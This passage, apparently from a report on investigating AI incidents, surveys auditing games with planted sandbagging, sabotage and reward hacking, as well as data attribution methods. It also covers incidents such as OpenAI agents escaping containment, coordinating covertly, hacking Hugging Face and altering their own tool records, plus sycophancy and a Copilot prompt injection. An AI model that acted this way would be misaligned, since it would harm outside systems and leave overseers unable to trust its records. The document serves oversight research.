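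None of the top three tools requires looking inside the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also got their best results from this kind of tool in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where they planted secrets such as a hidden word. These tools can still require more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Many services don't let customers write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format, but an investigator who has the weights can always do both.

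These techniques probably work partly because they make a model reproduce traces of its training data. One planted behavior was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the investigator had a model with this behavior write the user's messages, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, which suggested what to test next. The investigator then found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Having the model complete raw text worked best on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs. Investigators can therefore sometimes use the weights to get clues about training data that the developer has lost or withheld.

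Tools for inspecting internal values raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agents often failed to use helpful evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The planted behavior was to write in the expected test answers instead of solving the problem, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and missed it. Altering a model to be more honest often made it admit to faults it did not have.

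These rates are also hard to apply to an incident like the backup case, where the investigator already knows the behavior. Sheshadri's investigator has to discover a behavior, and can succeed without learning what in training produced it. Success at this task is more relevant to whether an incident is part of a wider pattern, such as a general tendency to report success falsely. The rates also overstate how well a real investigator would do, because the test allows ten guesses and a real investigator would have to find out which one was right.

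### Decoys and false accusations

In most of these games, every model has something wrong with it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also included harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Of their five models, two concealed some of their abilities on tests, and three had been given odd but harmless habits. The investigating team had the weights and 160 person-hours, but was not allowed to train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, accusing all three harmless models and missing one of the two concealing models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both concealing models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so an improvement did not prove concealment.

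The investigators did much better when the models had no training in concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 test transcripts that an automated agent had produced. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it. A developer that kept only the summary and average scores would therefore have lost the evidence against the other two.

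The auditor in this game had far less time and much less access to the models than Taylor's team did. Whether artifacts are enough can depend more on how well the model's behavior is hidden than on how much the developer kept.

### Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint

The simplest way to compare saved models is to count how often each one misbehaves. The company in the backup incident could run its fine-tuned checkpoint and its deployed model from the same point in the transcript. If false reports rose from 2 percent to 30 percent between them, something in reinforcement learning probably caused the increase. The company wouldn't need the missing optimizer state, because this test doesn't require resuming training. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining would be less informative, since a model at that stage may not follow an agent's instructions at all.

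Counting shows at which stage the behavior appeared, but not why. Shenoy and colleagues tried to get the model to describe what changed. They fine-tuned about 600 copies of one starting model, each with a known behavior. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, that can be added to any of the copies to make it answer questions about its behavior. Finally, they added the adapter to models that other researchers had trained from the same starting model and whose behaviors were unknown.

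On the 56 models described above, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59 percent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best tool that inspects internal values. The adapter's lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for completing raw text. On the replica of the model with the hidden objective, answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviors with the adapter and two without it. But none of the answers mentioned the objective behind those behaviors, so an investigator could identify many symptoms correctly this way and still not find the cause.

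The adapter also depends on the right starting checkpoint. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviors that the starting model lacked and later fine-tuning introduced. The adapter described them in 22 and 26 percent of answers. When the starting model already had the behaviors, the figures fell to 8 and 10 percent.

Another weakness is that the adapter can memorize the models it trained on. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, reduced this problem by blending pairs of fine-tuned models:

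$$\tilde w = \lambda w_A + (1-\lambda)\,w_B$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of two models trained from the same checkpoint, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The blend shows some of both models' behaviors, so it provides a new training example for the adapter without further fine-tuning. Training on these blends raised the share of correct descriptions on Sheshadri's models by 4.7 percentage points. Preparing an adapter still requires hundreds of fine-tuned models, but the adapter can then examine any number of models from the same checkpoint.

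Investigators can also compare internal values by running the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracting one set of values from the other. Sheshadri and colleagues summarize a 2025 experiment by Minder and colleagues, in which an automated agent used these differences to infer the subject of the fine-tuning data. The agent was significantly more accurate than agents that only prompted the model. This works partly because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of the model's internal values. Cywiński and colleagues considered the traces this leaves unrealistic, so for two of their three kinds of model, they mixed the conversations used to train in the secret with at least ten times as many unrelated ones. A flaw that developed gradually over a long and varied training run might leave a fainter trace.

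### Searching the training data

Comparing checkpoints may suggest what to look for in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example in which nobody planted the cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions of the model's internal values referred to the user's supposed native language well before the answer switched to it, and in one transcript before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

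The researchers made a specific guess before they found data that matched it, so the match is good evidence. It would have been weaker evidence if they had searched first and come up with an explanation afterwards, because a large dataset contains something related to almost any behavior. In the backup incident, a semantic search for "reports success after a failed check" might return hundreds of fine-tuning examples, but models trained without those examples might make false reports just as often.

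Such a search also needs data that many investigators cannot get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has its logs and prompts, but only the model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the fine-tuning data. Even the developer in the backup incident could miss a cause if it lay in the discarded reinforcement learning attempts.

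### An attribution calculation in steps

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior, without retraining. Influence functions, for example, estimate how a prediction would change if the developer removed one example or gave it more weight. TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020) uses saved checkpoints instead. It is based on the training rule introduced at the start, by which training on an example moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{train}}$, so the loss on any other text changes by about $-\eta\,g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{text}}$. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the products.

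Suppose the server agent has only two weights, and the investigator wants to know how one careless cleanup script in the fine-tuning data affected the sentence "All backups are intact."

1. Load a checkpoint and compute the gradient of the loss on that sentence, in the context of the incident. Say it is (2, −1).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the cleanup script at the same checkpoint. Say it is (3, 1).
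3. Multiply and add: 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5.
4. Multiply by the size of the training step, here 0.01. The result is 0.05, which means that training on the script lowers the loss on the sentence by about 0.05.
5. Repeat at the other checkpoint. If the gradients there are (1, 1) and (1, −2), the result is −0.01.
6. Add the results to get a score of 0.04.

The loss is a negative logarithm, so a score of 0.04 means the script made the false sentence about 4 percent more probable, for example 20.8 percent instead of 20 percent. The investigator scores every other example the same way and reads those with the highest scores.

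The score estimates immediate effects. It does not account for how later training might have amplified or erased the difference, and it assumes that the model stayed at each checkpoint for a while and was trained with the simple training rule. With Adam, an example's effect also depends on the optimizer's state, which the company did not save.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* reviews how attribution methods have performed. Tyler Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that the training examples with the most influence on a factual answer are not always those that state the fact, although the two align more closely in larger models. A passage that closely resembles the incident may therefore not be the one that caused it. In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues' set of tests for attribution methods, no single method was best at every task.

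### Whether attributions repeat across seeds

The same paper, from August 2026, is the one that analyzed the *PolyPythias* runs. It measures something different from TracIn, namely how far each example moved the weights toward their final values $w^*$:

$$\text{contribution} = 2\,\Delta_x\cdot(w^*-w) - \Delta_x\cdot\Delta$$

Here $w$ is the current weights, $\Delta$ is the change made by the whole batch, and $\Delta_x$ is the part of that change due to one example. Suppose a model has a single weight that is now 0 and will end at 10. A batch moves it to 3, and one example is responsible for 1 of those 3 units. The squared distance to the final value falls from 100 to 49, a drop of 51. The formula gives the example 2 × 1 × 10 − 1 × 3 = 17, a third of that drop.

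Calculating contributions exactly requires the weights at every training step, so they are usually approximated from saved checkpoints. To test this approximation, the researchers reran three stretches of the smallest model's training and stored the weights at every step. The correlation between exact and approximate contributions was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 near the end. Widely spaced checkpoints are therefore least reliable for the early stages, when the weights change fastest.

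Across ordinary seeds, literary text contributed relatively more early in training, and text about science and technology contributed relatively more later. Only the outlier run mentioned earlier broke this pattern. This gives some support to broad claims about what kind of data mattered, but it doesn't show that a document ranked near the top in one run would rank near the top in another. Each pattern combines many examples from 26 subject areas, so the peculiarities of single documents largely cancel out. The choice of target also matters. When the researchers used a TracIn-style score to measure influence on particular subjects, the ranking depended on the subject and did not consistently show the shift from literature to science.

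How much this matters depends on the purpose of the investigation. To explain one deployed model, an investigator needs the documents that shaped that model's training run, even if another seed would have given other documents more weight. A developer that wants to prevent a recurrence has to remove data that would also cause the behavior under a new seed, and a ranking from a single run may not identify that data.

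### What a planted cause leaves out

Planted behaviors are usually simpler than natural ones. Researchers choose one behavior, write material about it and train the model on that material for a short time. How they train the model also greatly affects how often an investigator succeeds. Averaged over all tools, Sheshadri's investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against disclosure, and in 22.2 percent of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these, if either, a natural flaw resembles.

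The investigators also know that there is probably something to find. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to the models from Taylor's game and found that 33 percent of answers from the two concealing models mentioned hidden abilities, compared with 15.8 percent of answers from comparable models that hid none. If an investigator initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that a model was hiding abilities, one such answer would raise that to only about 19 percent. In an incident, investigators know that harm occurred, but not whether it had a distinct cause in the training data. The agent may have deleted the backups because of the timeout and an unlucky draw, or because of many small influences that no list of documents would capture.

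Sometimes the cause is in code rather than a document. If the company's scoring code rewarded every claim of success, the fault lies in a few lines of that code. Data attribution could at best point to some of the model's own attempts that earned the reward, and only if the developer had kept them. Someone would still have to read the code to see why those attempts had scored well.

Even after a search or attribution method points to a dataset, the direct test is still to retrain the model with and without it. These methods therefore mainly help a developer choose which dataset is worth the expense of retraining.

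## Reports from investigations of real incidents

After a real incident, nobody can reveal the true cause the way the organizers of an auditing game reveal the one they planted. Confidence in the findings has to come from complete evidence and from experiments that test the explanation. In one of the best-documented cases, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, in July 2026.

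### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each meant to be isolated from the others and from the internet. About 95 percent of the agents that joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

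METR and OpenAI each published an account on August 26. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's account is a technical report.

According to METR, many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, because the specified vulnerability gave no way to reach the flag. They looked for other ways to pass, and on July 8 some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a server meant only for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. They soon worked out how to compute the flags, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained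 that way. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI found that the agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, a week after it ended. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting an intruder. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies kept separate records that agreed, which is strong evidence about what happened.

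### How complete the evidence was

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading. They received a copy of the message board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning.

METR at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. OpenAI then assembled a larger set of transcripts by searching for the board's address. When METR repeated the test on a new sample of 100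 messages, it identified the responsible agent for 99 and the exact action for 93.

METR concludes that its final set covers the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. For a sample result of 99 out of 100, the Wilson formula used earlier gives a range of 94.6 to 99.8 percent for the true share, so the sample supports a slightly weaker claim. The method is still good, and an investigator can use it wherever two records of the same events exist.

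The larger set changed the findings. METR learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had directed hundreds of others. METR did not learn until the last visit that agents had successfully altered some of their tool records. OpenAI had first searched for steps in the intrusion, and that search was poorly suited to finding behavior that nobody yet suspected.

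METR believes it had slightly more than 90 percent of the activity on the board. Some was missing because the agents' isolated environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but could not remember. METR estimates that resets erased 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after they found the board. Other activity was missing because some transcripts ended early.

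The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing power. METR found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, it hid the known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbors. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test also favored stretches with many known times, where estimates tend to be easier. In one transcript, an agent seemed to have altered a record before the message board even existed. METR now thinks this is wrong, possibly because of a bad time estimate. A developer can avoid such confusion by storing a time with every action.

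METR had much less evidence from before July 7, and saw only one transcript from that period. Agents had used an earlier message board on the same service, and on July 6 OpenAI switched to a new copy of the server. OpenAI told METR that this erased the earlier messages, but OpenAI wrote in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline on July 5. Later investigators may therefore be able to recover the messages.

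### AI analysts reading about other AI agents

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR could read only selected passages. It left most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR found these analysis agents' judgment much worse than a human researcher's. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One transcript showed an agent submitting malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, but the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

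GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. An investigator could reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat a sample of the analysis, though OpenAI would then have to let that model read the unredacted transcripts.

This reliance matters most for claims that something did not happen. METR's analysts searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found only three to six, none of which alerted anyone. A reader can check those cases, but nobody has checked by hand the many transcripts where the analysts found nothing.

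### Records that an agent can alter

METR found altered tool records in about 7 percent of its transcripts (at least 96), although investigators usually treat a transcript as a reliable account of what an agent did. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, and it saw no sign that an agent had successfully changed earlier entries. But it could not rule out subtler alterations, and its automated search missed some known cases.

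OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see." But METR found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, which seems to conflict with that statement. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI means only that nobody changed a log after it was written. METR also understands that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not use a grader that read transcripts, so the graders may never have seen the alterations. Neither organization explains the apparent conflict.

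The replay checks described earlier do not verify the tool results, so a transcript with a false tool result could pass all of them, even if the replay were exact. To find the false result, an investigator needs a record that the agent could not access, such as the network's logs or the logs of the company the agent attacked.

The message board has a similar weakness. By July 19, agents had gained enough control over the server to edit or delete messages relatively easily, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. METR found failed attempts to change messages but no successful ones. It thinks it unlikely that the copy was materially altered, but it had no transcripts from July 19 to check.

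### Locking down the model or studying it

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the workloads that used this family of research models and locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference with the main model and its derivatives. METR, which reached its agreement with OpenAI on July 29, could not query the model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access."

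Rerunning the evaluation with the original model would have risked another break-in. The model had repeatedly escaped from the environment meant to contain it. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents based on a different internal model used keys and code left over from the earlier activity to regain control of the software server.

METR had the transcript of an agent deciding to join the attack, but without the model it could not resample to find out whether the agent would have joined in 1 of 100 continuations or in 99. Encryption at least leaves resampling possible later, and it preserves evidence that the company may have a legal duty to keep.

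Studying the decision would also be much less dangerous than repeating the evaluation. An investigator could resample only the agent's next few steps, on a computer with no network connection and without executing any of the commands. OpenAI would still have to decrypt the weights and guard them while the experiment ran.

### What prompted the attack

The strongest evidence about the situation comes from a comparison between tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

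$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The agents did not choose their tasks, which makes this comparison more convincing than most observational evidence. But it doesn't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of extra time, because an agent that can't solve its task may keep searching for days instead of stopping. OpenAI also found that agents with a higher reasoning effort used the board more often. An experiment could separate the effects of impossibility and time by giving some agents solvable tasks and others unsolvable ones, and stopping all of them after the same number of steps.

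The other agents were also part of the situation. METR counted 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. Their decisions were not independent, because they read the same messages and the attack began with working credentials that one agent had found and shared. If that agent had ended its run a day earlier, there might have been no attack. The episode is therefore closer to one observation than to 533 as evidence of how often such an evaluation leads to an attack. To measure that rate, OpenAI would have to repeat the entire evaluation many times in a sealed copy of its network.

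METR had its AI analysts label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 agents cited an interest in the scorer and 21 cited a wish to help the other agents, with some citing both. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. Stated reasons can also mislead, as the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues showed, so the agents' reasons are best treated as suggestions for what to change in an experiment.

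OpenAI did run one experiment on the situation, using a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and scaffolding of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of what it was with the simpler prompts used for research models. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and does not name the model it tested. Access to the main model had been restricted, so the test may have used a different one. The experiment also changed the prompt and the scaffolding together, so it does not separate their effects. Even if the result holds up, it shows that a safeguard works but not what prompted the attack, as with the repairs that Canale and Soulis tested.

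### Whether training was the cause

METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how the main model was trained. The only published evidence of how it arose therefore comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI used AI to search the reasoning, actions and outputs in millions of past rollouts, including those from reinforcement learning. It found that agents had received rewards for getting around the limits of their tasks. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and earned the reward. OpenAI also measured how often agents probed off-limits infrastructure, and found that the rate increased over part of a training run that contributed to the main model. In a similar analysis, unauthorized communication between agents stayed about equally common,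 but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, became much more frequent.

Rewards for probing could explain why probing increased during training, but so could other changes over the same period. The model may have become better at finding weaknesses it would have tried to exploit anyway. Later tasks may have been harder or more often broken, and longer attempts would have given agents more opportunities to probe.

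The examples of rewarded cheating make a causal explanation more plausible, but a few examples don't show the overall effect. That depends on whether attempts that included probing earned more reward than other attempts at the same task. If, for example, probing succeeded 30 percent of the time on broken tasks and honest attempts succeeded 5 percent of the time, training would favor probing. If probing usually failed on tasks that an honest attempt could solve, training would discourage it. OpenAI could make this comparison using stored rollouts and rewards, without training anything. It could also apply the same search to a training run whose model did not take part in the attack, to see whether probing increased there too.

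According to the technical report, the research model trained while agents already had an unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI believes that the agents' habit of using improvised channels began with training on an official collaboration tool, and that rewards then reinforced it. To test this, the company could return to a checkpoint from before the first message board, repeat the later training several times with the server blocked and several times with it unblocked, and give every resulting model the same evaluation. Replaying the recorded attempts would not be enough, because a model without a message board would make different attempts.

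OpenAI's report describes no retraining experiment of this kind. The company is instead changing its pretraining data, rewards, monitoring and evaluations all at once. This is a sensible way to prevent another incident, but if the next model behaves well, nobody will know which change was responsible.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

An earlier incident at OpenAI was much simpler to trace. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

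OpenAI had most of the artifacts an investigator could want, including the previous version of the model, the training signals and the test results from before the release. But none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

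The old version was less sycophantic, so the cause had to be something the update changed. OpenAI believed that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This explanation is reasonable, since people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them. But OpenAI did not report retraining the model with any one of the changes removed, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed. It also did not publish how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update.

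### Three bugs in the servers

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, attributes the decline to three bugs rather than to the models' weights. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third affected the step that selects the most probable tokens as candidates for sampling. On Google's TPU chips, a fast approximate version of this step sometimes returned the wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

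The last bug was hard to reproduce for the reasons described in the section on numerical analysis. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not examine the failures directly. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different systems, which made the complaints look contradictory.

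Anthropic eventually reproduced the fault in the token-selection step with a short program that gave wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor. The accounts of GPT-4o and the Hugging Face attack include no such direct test of the cause. Anthropic also reported that misrouting, another of the problems, affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 percent during the worst hour.

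An investigator who resampled the archived weights on a working server would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed the complaints as chance. It is therefore worth running the same weights through the serving software used at the time before looking for a cause in training.

### Claude's unauthorized access to real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's misconfiguration had given them access. Forkast reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure."

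Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If some of those runs had no working internet connection, this figure underestimates the chance that a model will attack a real system when it can. A better estimate would count only the runs that had a working connection.

Anthropic later searched far more widely, using a two-stage scan described in its alignment assessment of the incidents. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one incident from January did not come to light until August.

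Finding known cases is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all four. The January case also shows the value of keeping transcripts for a long time, since seven months passed before anyone knew there was something to look for.

The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not fully why they attacked them. They may have believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and an investigator could test this by resampling with an accurate description of the network. The misconfiguration is a less satisfying explanation of Claude's behavior in general, because a Claude model also took unauthorized actions when it had been given internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions this incident,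 which involved Claude Mythos 5 in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. At the end of August, Anthropic was still analyzing both sets of incidents.

### Who decides what investigators may see

All these developers chose what to disclose about their own failures. Outsiders examined the evidence only in METR's investigation at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period it covered and agreed to only seven questions. The investigation left out the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, any wider pattern of incidents, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI said it chose the period to run from the first time a model gained administrator access to the software server to the last significant attack on Hugging Face. That period is reasonable for an account of the attack, but it excludes the training period, which an investigator would need to study to find the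 cause.

OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed it to publish only 30 word for word. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except what it notes in the text. It also acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of its judgments during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. An investigator that depends on the goodwill of the company it is investigating can hardly avoid this pressure.

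Anthropic has used similar terms for reviews that were not investigations of the Claude incidents. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated purpose of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

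The developers' concern about competitors is a stronger reason to limit what investigators publish than what they examine, since OpenAI was able to show METR unredacted transcripts on its own premises. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. METR would have needed both kinds of access to estimate the attack's likelihood and look for its origin in training.

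The table compares the published answers to the four questions.

| Case | What happened | How likely it was | What in the situation prompted it | What in training produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Largely answered, with small gaps in the records | Not measured | Strong evidence that unsolvable tasks contributed; one preliminary experiment on prompts and scaffolding | Plausible explanation from old rollouts; no retraining published |
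| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | Answered | No rate published | Not separated from the effects of training | Traced to one update; the effect of each change is uncertain |
| Claude serving bugs, 2025 | Answered | Answered for misrouted requests | Answered: faults in routing, configuration and software | Nothing; the weights were not at fault |
| Claude's unauthorized access, 2026 | Answered for the incidents found | Six runs in the first 141,006 reviewed; rate per opportunity unclear | A misconfiguration made it possible; the models' reasons need separate tests | Analysis still under way at the end of August 2026 |

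## Records that developers keep and rules that require them

In the Hugging Face case, METR could read the agents' reasoning because OpenAI had chosen to store it, but could not resample their decisions because the company had also chosen to restrict access to the weights. Researchers have proposed lists of what developers should keep for investigators, and lawmakers have begun to require a small part of what is on those lists.

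### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what an incident report should contain and what a developer should keep and show investigators on request. The report would give the exact version of the model, settings such as the temperature and seed, basic facts about each tool, and logs without private details. The developer would keep the complete logs, a list of changes for every new version, and any errors the tools returned. Ezell and colleagues also want separate logs for each part of the scaffolding. Without them, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the failure was in the model or in a filter that should have screened its input.

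Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant pass confidential data to an attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories do not explain why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have treated them as the user's, or it may have classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues had only public information, so their example illustrates what is missing but doesn't test whether their list would be enough.

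In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report should contain when an attacker has compromised an agent. Their list, also only a proposal, adds every read from and write to the agent's memory, the identity under which the agent used each tool, and its messages to other agents. If an attacker planted a false instruction in the agent's memory weeks before the harm, a transcript of the final session might show the agent reading the instruction but not where it came from.

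### What different investigators can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun start from what an investigator can access, rather than from a list of records. Full (white-box) access covers the weights, the training data and the code that produced the model. Partial (grey-box) access covers the prompts, logs and tool records of a deployed system, but not the model's internals. Outside (black-box) access covers only the system's inputs and outputs.

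Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply this to the invented financial firm mentioned earlier, whose assistant promotes a fraudulent product. The model's provider has full access and links the behavior to poisoned fine-tuning examples, a finding they rate as high confidence. The firm has partial access and can show that a suspicious entry in the assistant's document store doesn't reproduce the behavior by itself, which they rate as medium confidence. A regulator with outside access can show that the harmful advice is systematic, but not whether the model or its inputs caused it, and the provider has since updated the model. The high rating is generous, because they themselves treat attribution methods as indicators, not proof.

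They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, as investigators of ordinary computers do when they copy a machine's memory before its disk:

1. values in the memory of the GPUs, which the next request may overwrite;
2. the full context the model received, which vanishes with the request unless software saves it;
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit;
4. the working memory of the server that runs the agent;
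5. server logs;
6. document stores that the model searches, which change as people edit them;
7. records of the agent's actions, and its stored memory;
8. weights and checkpoints;
9. training data and records of the training process.

The evidence at the end of the list lasts longest and is often the most useful for finding a cause in training, but usually only the developer has it, and the customer who first notices the harm can get little of it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their framework, including this order, on real investigations. The order depends on company policy as much as on technology, since a developer can erase a checkpoint in a moment or keep a server log for years.

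### What an agent left on a real computer

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined working software. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, and performed one action at a time. After each action they copied the disk, then compared consecutive copies to find out which files had changed. They sort the evidence into five groups:

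| Group | What the disk contained | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The model's reasoning, inside the session transcripts | Some model providers send only a summary |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, permissions and older copies of the settings | The full tool descriptions sent to the model |
| Knowledge | Memory files, daily notes and a search index | The exact context at each call |
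| Communication | Messages, attachments and often the sender | Which parts of the transcript the user saw |
| Actions | Tool calls with their results, and scheduled tasks | Older runtime logs that could confirm them |

OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it restarts, but keeps the transcripts. Gruber and Hilgert point out that a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. After a day, an investigator may no longer be able to compare the two. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index. This helps an investigator, but the user may believe the conversation is gone.

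The same request sometimes left different evidence. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of periodic duties. An investigator who looked only at the scheduled tasks could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the request.

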